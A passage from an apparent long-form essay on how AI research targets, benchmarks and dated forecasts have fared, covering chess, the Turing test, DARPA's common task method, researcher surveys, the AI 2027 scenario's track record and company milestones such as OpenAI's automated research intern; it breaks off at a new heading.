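A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six half-moves ahead means scoring 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot change the decision, reduces this to about 86,000 at best. Each further half-move then requires about six times as much computing on average. A team with a faster machine could therefore expect its program to play better the next year without a new idea, whereas a team trying to imitate human judgement needed several new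 ideas before it won a game. From 1970, the annual tournaments for programs counted only wins. In 1973 the leading team, from Northwestern University, stopped trying to select promising moves, searched all of them, and won that year's championship.

Chess is a fairly good example of deception in Stanley and Lehman's sense, because playing well was not a step towards the understanding of human thought that McCarthy wanted. But the complaint assumes that a different target would have led to that understanding, and no field that chose one is available for comparison. Chess was later useful in developing a more general method. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used a single design to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi through self-play, and beat the strongest conventional programs. By then the researchers' target had changed from winning at chess to finding one method that could win at all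 three games.

### The Turing test

A program passes the Turing test, or imitation game, if a judge cannot tell it from a person. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that AI researchers should stop aiming to pass the test, and that this aim was damaging the field.

Hayes and Ford objected to the Turing test as a research goal on several grounds. The result depends on the judge's skill, so a program can pass because the judge asked poor questions. The test also gives researchers little guidance, since a program that is far from passing and one that is slightly closer both fail. And it rewards machines for hiding their abilities. In Turing's own example, the machine waits about thirty seconds before adding two numbers, then gets the sum wrong. A research programme aimed at the test would have to spend effort on making machines worse at arithmetic.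 Ford and Hayes later compared this with the history of flight, in which engineers succeeded after they stopped trying to copy birds.

These are good reasons not to use the Turing test as a milestone, but they are weak evidence that it harmed anyone's research. Almost no funders paid for work on it. The main contest, which the businessman Hugh Loebner sponsored from 1991, offered $100,000 for a full pass. It attracted mostly small conversational programs that relied on evasive tricks, and few leading laboratories took part.

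Language models eventually passed the Turing test, though nobody was aiming for that. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Koch and Peterson remark that passing the test required a market for automated customer service rather than a theory of the mind.

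### The common task method

Speech research also provides the best evidence for fixed targets. Before the mid-1980s DARPA had no systematic way to judge the work it paid for. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered "patient money" that came with no required results, and demonstrations judged by how much they astonished the audience. According to a passage from Roland and Shiman that Koch and Peterson quote, grant holders also avoided embarrassing each other in front of DARPA's managers, who learned to look for sweat and nervousness in the speaker.

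In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first one in 1987. Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, describes the essentials: a formal score, a shared body of training data and an open contest between approaches. In speech recognition it worked like this:

1. DARPA chose a task, such as transcribing recorded sentences, and gave every team the same recordings to train on.
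2. The teams ran their systems on new recordings that they had not heard before.
3. The government's standards laboratory scored all the results in the same way, by the share of words each system got right.
4. The teams explained their methods to each other, and came back the next year for another round.

The score was crude, since it penalised a system as much for writing "a" instead of "the" as for writing "dancer" instead of "cancer". But it settled an argument that years of discussion had not. Linguists had dismissed statistical models as "dumb engineering". In 1987 a hidden Markov model from the company BBN narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's system, which used hand-written rules. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model won easily.

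Speech recognition kept improving for decades. IBM's system got 43% of the words wrong in recorded telephone conversations in 1995, and 5.5% by 2017. According to a summary by AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, an article by Liberman and Wayne credits ten DARPA programmes over 40 years with the core of today's speech and translation technology. Wayne ran some of this work, but the fall in error rates doesn't depend on his opinion.

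This is a serious problem for the view that fixed scores usually mislead. Stanley and Lehman worry that benchmarks shut out unfashionable ideas, but here a benchmark helped one gain acceptance. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s. They could win by 1987 because computers had become fast enough and there was enough recorded speech. Ten years earlier, the same contest might have led researchers to abandon them.

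The dispute over Harpy also influenced the method. The National Research Council reports that, after the dispute, DARPA and the researchers agreed carefully on test procedures in advance. It also says that the annual evaluations spread the best techniques quickly into products, but may have narrowed the range of approaches people tried.

### Koch and Peterson on the narrowing of the field

Koch and Peterson examined that suspicion for AI as a whole. They interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA managers who introduced benchmarking. They also counted papers on five approaches to machine learning among 90,000 published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018.

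In their account, benchmarking at first made the field more varied. Any method with a good score could get attention, whatever theory it was based on, and several families of methods became popular in turn during the 1990s and 2000s. Researchers still judged methods by other standards too. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data could stand out even if its final score was ordinary.

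A neural network called AlexNet won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of its rivals. Its design was close to that of a network from 1989, but it had 60 million weights instead of about 10,000, and its makers trained it on graphics chips. The number of papers on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, rose steeply from 2013. The number of papers on other approaches stayed level, so their share of the field fell.

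Koch and Peterson give two main reasons. First, if only a record score gets a paper published, a researcher's safest choice is to make a small improvement to the leading system. Second, the surest way to improve a neural network was to make it bigger, which suited companies with a lot of money and data. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI, against about $6 billion from the US government. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced the learning curve, so the field stopped routinely reporting how fast a system learns, which Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni wanted to measure in 2015.

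A later version of the study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, puts more weight on how benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks excelled at it. Those networks were also so hard to interpret that reviewers had little but the score to judge them by.

The two authors credit benchmarking with much of AI's most dramatic progress and do not think it was a mistake. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, goes further in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). He thinks so many people looked down on neural networks that, without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept them.

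The paper counts show when the field narrowed but not why. Graphics chips and large datasets arrived at the same time, as Koch and Peterson stress, and researchers also abandon methods when a better one appears. The narrowing did harm only if the neglected methods had something to offer. They are most likely to have helped with learning from few examples, which language models still do poorly. But nobody knows what those methods would have achieved with the same money.

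### Comparing the cases

Selection and hindsight weaken all of these histories, because historians write about programmes that were famous or failed expensively, and already know how they ended. Each case also has a rival explanation. Cheap workstations might have defeated the Fifth Generation project even with a better plan, and hidden Markov models might have prevailed without DARPA's competitions, since IBM was already working on the models.

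The most informative comparison is within Strategic Computing, under which DARPA funded both speech recognition and a robot vehicle in the same years. DARPA tested speech systems every year against rivals on unseen recordings, but judged the vehicle mainly by demonstrations. Speech recognition improved steadily and continued after the programme ended, while the vehicle project closed. The comparison can't show that testing caused the difference, because driving may have been the harder problem for the computers of the 1980s.

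The table sets out four features on which the cases differ.

| Case | Clear score | Free choice of method | Regular comparison of rivals | Success useful in itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Understanding Research | Yes, with gaps | Yes | Mainly at the end | Partly |
| Fifth Generation | For speed only | No | No | Little |
| Strategic Computing's three applications | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
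| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turing test | No | Yes | Rarely | Disputed |
| Common task method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the common task method has all four. Chess has the first three, and researchers made rapid progress at it, but that progress turned out to be less valuable to them than they had hoped. A clear score, free choice of method and frequent comparison seem to help people reach a target, but they don't affect whether the target is a good one.

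Readers can easily read too much into such a table. If an analyst sorts six cases into successes and failures, an irrelevant feature that is equally likely to be present or absent in each case has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the outcomes perfectly, in one direction or the other. An analyst who tries twenty such features has a 47% chance of finding at least one that fits. The four features here have some independent support, because each also follows from the arguments about deception and Goodhart's law, but the six cases alone could not establish them.

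The distance to the target mattered too. Roberts's advisers cut his target vocabulary from 10,000 words to 1,000, and a team reached it in five years. The plans for the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing, by contrast, depended on several inventions being made in the right order. DARPA's later speech programmes also followed a sequence, from 1,000-word questions about ships to newspaper articles read aloud, and then to news broadcasts and telephone calls. But the managers revised their milestones along the way, setting each new task after seeing how the systems had done on earlier ones.

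Who sets the test also matters. DARPA chose the tasks and an outside laboratory did the scoring. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that AI developers now highlight benchmarks mainly to position their products in the market, and that they often present a result as progress towards AGI without establishing that the test measures what its name suggests. A developer who can pick the benchmark after seeing the scores can make itself look good far more easily than BBN could in 1987.

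The 2015 roadmap met only some of these standards. It proposed a clear score and a public competition, and it left the design of the Learner open. But success at its tasks, like success at chess, would have been of little use in itself.

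## The record of dated forecasts and milestone surveys

AI researchers have left a long record of dated forecasts, and most of the famous early ones expected too much too soon.

### Early forecasts by individuals

Turing's forecast of 1950 was unusually precise. He thought that in about fifty years a computer with a memory of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average questioner "will not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification" after five minutes. Home computers in 2000 had about that much memory, roughly 125 megabytes, but no program could hold such a conversation. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had convinced a third of its judges. That met Turing's figure, mostly because the persona excused the program's bad English. GPT-4.5 went far beyond the figure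 in 2025, about 25 years later than Turing had predicted.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, made four predictions at a conference in 1957 and published them the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the first, that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that computers would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

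In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. A computer did not beat the reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997, about thirty years after their deadline. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for some sixty years, though few mathematicians would call it important. Critics still argue about the value of music written by computers. Some theories in psychology did become programs, but most did not.

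Simon (1998) told a correspondent that his and Newell's predictions rested on what computers could already do, not on the Turing test. Computers could already design small electric motors, play a fair game of draughts and compose music in the style of Palestrina. Simon and Newell also pointed to the speed of research. Inferring later success from such early results is Bar-Hillel's fallacy of the first step.

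In a 1967 textbook, Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". Most still remained outside it in the 1990s. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky later denied saying this, so the quotation may not reflect what he believed.

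A later forecast, made by the mathematician Timothy Gowers in 2000, was more cautious. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he foresaw a golden age in which computers would do the dull parts of mathematics. He expected it to be short, because within a century computers would prove theorems well enough to transform research completely. A team at Carnegie Mellon University announced in April 2026 that the golden age was beginning, and by October AI systems were solving open problems by the hundred. Gowers had the stages in the right order, but the first was much shorter than a reader in 2000 would have guessed.

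### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Famous failures are a biased sample because people remember the forecasts that went badly wrong. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on a larger sample. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the median if a source reported many experts' opinions.

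The 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed varied so widely that gaps of fifty years between dates were common. Just over a third, 34 in all, placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, whether the forecaster was writing in 1960 or 2010. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. They rejected the theory because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

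Their best-known finding was that experts and non-experts gave almost the same dates. It turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they had misread a column that recorded how a forecaster reached a date, and both of them accept the correction. The column marked predictions that relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three other people had therefore appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation:

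| Forecasters | Share of dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although each is small. AGI researchers gave the earliest dates, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The table doesn't show which group was most accurate.

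Public predictions also overrepresent people with something striking to say. When Donald Michie polled computer scientists in the 1970s, most seem to have expected human-level AI no earlier than 2014. The collection appears to count the whole poll as one prediction.

Armstrong and Sotala had a good explanation for the poor record. Experts judge well when a task repeats and they get quick feedback, and AGI forecasters have neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, which is hard work of a known kind, from insight, which is a new idea. Project managers can estimate grind, such as making a video game, fairly well, but nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They remarked that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone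 will prove such conjectures.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) later studied several famous predictions one by one in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

### How the researcher surveys work

A survey avoids some of this bias by asking many researchers the same question. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The typical answer gave even odds that, by some time between 2040 and 2050, a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

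Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) set a higher standard in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*: a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In spring 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They also asked about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each respondent saw only a few, so some milestones had as few as 24 answers.

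The survey asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance, such as 50%, of being feasible. It asked the other half for the chance that the milestone would be feasible within a given time, such as twenty years. People answer the two forms differently, although a consistent person would give the same forecast either way. When Grace repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the first group put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) averages the two because nobody knows which is more accurate.

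Another change of wording made an even larger difference. Some respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close, but the 2023 respondents gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Perhaps full automation seemed harder to the second group because they first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

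The published date also combines many people's forecasts, so it need not match any one of them. The surveyors fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and report the year when the average reaches 50%. If one researcher gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2030 and another gives it 10%, the survey reports 2030 as the median date, although neither thinks the chance is 50%. In 2016 the averaging hid a large regional difference. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outdo people at everything in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

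The combined date barely moved for six years, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 one. Then ChatGPT came out, and a year later the date was 2047. That is 24 years after the survey, within the range where Armstrong and Sotala found many earlier predictions. Forecasters on the website Metaculus changed their estimate of when someone would announce the first general AI system by more. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that their median went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

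### Six milestones from 2016

The forecasts for narrower milestones are more useful than those for AGI because several of the milestones have now happened. The table adds each median number of years to mid-2016.

| Milestone | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon, beat leading professionals in 2019 |
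| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Missed; robots in demonstrations were usually still slower in 2025 |
| Write a simple program, such as one that sorts a list | Late 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | Early 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper in 2025; the best student had scored 90 |
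| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | Late 2059 | AI systems did this in 2026, mostly for problems that people had posed |

The survey's forecasts were nearly right for poker, too optimistic for laundry, about three years too late for programs and essays, and decades too late for mathematics. The mathematics result in the last row needs a qualification, because the full wording also required the machine to think up the theorems. Scoring is also awkward because a milestone can count as reached before anybody tries it. The 2023 survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could choose to do it and succeed in under a year.

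Apart from laundry, the six milestones arrived in the order the respondents expected. Six milestones out of 32 are too few to prove much, especially when someone has picked them knowing the outcomes. But the respondents seem to have been better at judging which mental tasks were harder for machines than at judging how long each would take.

Seven years later, in 2023, respondents had revised their forecasts for mathematics but still put the milestones decades away. The combined forecast was 22 years (2045) for proving publishable theorems and 27 years (2050) for solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems.

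### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

The newest large effort is a panel that answers new questions every few weeks or months, so its members learn sooner how accurate their forecasts are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first three rounds, which began in June 2025. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each round and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and the organisers survey the public as well.

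The experts surveyed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. AI solved one the year after these forecasts.

Experts were also too cautious about a test of hard programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The test changes its problems regularly, and later sets may be harder.

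Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's estimates of when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. In the round that opened in April 2026, the median estimates were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If AI continues to progress faster than forecast, the superforecasters will probably be the closest, despite knowing less about AI than the experts.

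The wording of a question also led to a misreading of this panel's forecasts. The question described several scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later say that each came closest to the truth. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the fastest scenario. The organisers first mistakenly reported this expected share as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected their report after critics complained.

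Some recent forecasts also overestimated progress. In a separate survey about 2025, forecasters expected the best score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* concludes that these forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated the revenue of AI companies and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expect human-level AI soon and people who expect it late did about equally well. Their accuracy over one year therefore couldn't show which group's long-range forecasts to believe.

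### Mathematics outruns the forecasts

The largest recent forecasting errors were in mathematics. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath opened in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its research-level problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. This is an extreme case of a pattern already described in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), in which AI systems take only months to reach the top of tests designed to last for years.

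Then AI systems began to solve problems that nobody had solved before. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven.

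A company that publishes its own successes can make progress look broader than it is. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoided this by starting from a list of problems ranked by how often mathematicians' papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, against a quarter of human results over the past decade.

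On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected the proof in 2035.

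The example that Armstrong and Sotala chose in 2012 supports their point, though probably not in the way they imagined. Insight can come earlier or later than expected, so a forecaster who allows for a long delay should also allow for an early surprise. In mathematics, unlike most work, a program can check a proof automatically, so developers can reward an AI system for correct proofs as often as they like. Forecasts for work without such a check, such as nursing or running a company, may not overestimate the time needed by nearly as much.

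### Scoring AI 2027

In April 2025, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future. In the story, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027, then speeds up AI research until superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. The story's many dated predictions make it unusually easy to check.

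*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from early October 2025, gave the most favourable score. It put progress about one month behind the story, or roughly 83% of the predicted pace over the first six months. The forecasters' own review, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), gave a lower score. It calculated a pace for each measurable prediction, where 0.5 means that something due in six months took a year. The overall pace was about 0.65 when averaged across categories, or 0.75 when averaged across individual predictions.

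The story's record was mixed. It predicted a best SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It predicted $18 billion in yearly revenue for a leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also started too far ahead because it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research when the story began.

They repeated the exercise in August 2026 and got a pace of 70% to 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Their section on early 2026, which was about the automation of coding, had proved largely accurate. The next section was less accurate. In it, they predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects, which does not seem to have happened, and that a leading company would have much better security than any company actually has.

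The forecasters moved their own dates later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated programmer forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would arrive before 2029. On 10 November everyone who wrote the latest update expected such an AI in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

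Most of the November change came from one report by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* forecast. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their own model.

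When an event that was very unlikely under a model seems to happen, the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outsiders can't properly examine the evidence because Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report. The magazine adds that even most people who worry about such risks think the extreme ones are a few years away.

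By contrast, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks. He says the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* projected. METR's figure and Naam's can both be right, since AI could speed up research a good deal by doing many short tasks well, while the date at which it can replace researchers depends heavily on long tasks.

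### What a wrong date shows

Dates are weak evidence for distrusting every plan for AGI because of the early failures, as people often do, or for trusting the current plan because of the recent surprises, as they may soon do. Turing's forecast was off by 25 years, but a machine that learns, like the child machine he proposed, eventually passed his test. The DARPA speech programme met its deadline with Harpy, but the field then built on the ideas that Harpy had dropped.

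A plan can also miss its date because nobody carries it out. Armstrong and Sotala class a plan as a conditional prediction, a claim about what will follow if somebody does certain things. If the plan is never funded, a missed date doesn't show whether its steps would have worked.

In mathematics, too, the forecasts had the wrong dates but the right order. The 2016 respondents put the Putnam contest about ten years before research mathematics. The two milestones were reached in that order but within a year of each other, the Putnam twenty-four years early and research mathematics more than thirty years early. A roadmap with those two milestones would have had the right sequence, but its budget would have been badly wrong if it had set aside ten years for the second step.

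Milestones that arrive in an unexpected order are more damaging, because planners arrange them by what seems basic. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected a robot to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and AI to be able to prove publishable theorems five years after that. The theorems came first, and electricians still do the wiring. In *Life* magazine's version of Minsky's forecast, one machine would have intellectual and manual skills at the same time, but the AI systems built since then can discuss Shakespeare but lack the manual skill to grease a car.

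This would refute a roadmap in a way that it does not refute the survey, because the respondents said only that wiring would probably come before mathematics, not that mathematics depended on it. A roadmap that required manual skills before advanced reasoning would have been wrong about that dependence, and a team following it would have delayed work on mathematics until its robots could handle cables.

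The third kind of surprise is a machine that reaches a milestone without the abilities people thought it would need. Chess was an early example, and the Riemann hypothesis may be the latest. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into a giant computer to prove it. Yudkowsky says that for decades people had named the proof as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A mathematician working with a language model produced the actual proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that such models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

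Expectations about the proof were more accurate than expectations about what would produce it. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that the proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas, which fits Tao's expectation. Someone can therefore be right about what a problem requires but wrong about what kind of machine could supply it.

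If a machine can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't run a household, the proof is a poor test of general ability, and planners who used it as one of the last milestones on a roadmap would announce success too early. The missing abilities might be exactly what AGI still requires, and the planners would need another milestone to test for them.

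## Stages and dates that AI companies have set themselves

AI companies and research groups have also tried to grade machines on many abilities at once, rather than on a single famous result. Most of their schemes are only scales, which rank machines but include no plan for building a better one. The schemes look like roadmaps because they have numbered levels or percentages that lead up to AGI.

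### Levels and scores

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded AI systems by comparing their performance with people's. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "competent" system does at least as well as half of skilled adults, an "expert" one at least as well as 90% of them and a "virtuoso" one at least as well as 99%. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues graded narrow and general systems separately, rating the chess program Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI and the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging general AI.

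These levels are in the right order by definition, since a machine that outperforms 99% of skilled adults also outperforms half of them. But that order gives a research director no reason to fund work on memory before vision. Morris and colleagues also left the choice of tasks to others, so people can still disagree about which level a machine has reached. The scale is more useful as shorthand, as in a 2025 safety paper where DeepMind's researchers used the 99% level to specify which machines their precautions were for. They thought such a machine plausible by 2030.

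In March 2026 Ryan Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a more testable scheme. They divided cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory and social cognition. Machines and a representative sample of adults would do the same tasks, and the results would show where each machine falls in the human range for each faculty. Good tests did not yet exist for all ten, so DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones.

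*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead gives a single score for ten abilities worth 10 points each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned all 10 points for mathematics, up from GPT-4's 4, but both models got zero for storing long-term memories. A machine could therefore score 90% and still be unable to remember anything it learned yesterday, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. Extrapolating the total can also produce bad forecasts. It rose 30 points in the 29 months between the two models and would reach 100% in early 2029 at that rate, but the trend gives no reason to expect the 10 points for memory storage, which had not improved at all.

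OpenAI's five levels come closest to a plan. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they run from chatbots to "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people do, then to agents that act for their users, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Each level is a kind of product, and OpenAI worked on the early ones roughly in turn. The order of the later levels is less clear. By autumn 2026 OpenAI's models were solving famous open problems, which surely counts as helping with invention, while its coding agents often still needed a person to step in during half a day's work. OpenAI published no test for completing a level, so it could count the agent level as either finished or unfinished.

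### The automated research intern

OpenAI's dated goals are easier to check. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he described these goals as the main focus of the company's research.

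On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post gives several kinds of evidence:

- In mid-August, coding agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, people had still worked more hours in total than the agents.
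- The median researcher, ranked by agent use, spent more than $600 a day on agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000.
- Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since records began in January 2025.
- Between January and July, agents generally became more successful at tasks of several lengths.

The figure of 3.1 measures running time, so it doesn't mean that each researcher gained the equivalent of three colleagues. An agent that runs day and night logs three eight-hour workdays in 24 hours, so about one such agent per person at work would produce the figure. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that this running time produces 3.1 times as much research. Available computing power also grew a great deal over the same period, which could explain some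 of the extra experiments.

OpenAI itself similarly says that as agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do become the bottleneck. If writing code takes 40% of the time on a project and agents make it three times as fast, the project takes 0.6 + 0.4/3, or about 73%, of the original time, so it goes 1.36 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only 1.67 times as fast.

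Agents did very little of the deciding about what to research. OpenAI sorted their output into six phases of research (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating), and high-level planning made up a minimal share. Word counts exaggerate this, because a good decision may take one sentence while a program takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

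The most persuasive evidence may be that fewer researchers were asking for technical help in one of the company's main support channels, and that one team had stopped holding its help sessions. Nobody had set a target for either, so staff had little reason to distort them. Spending on agents is easier to inflate, especially in a company that has promised the public an automated intern.

### Interruptions on the way

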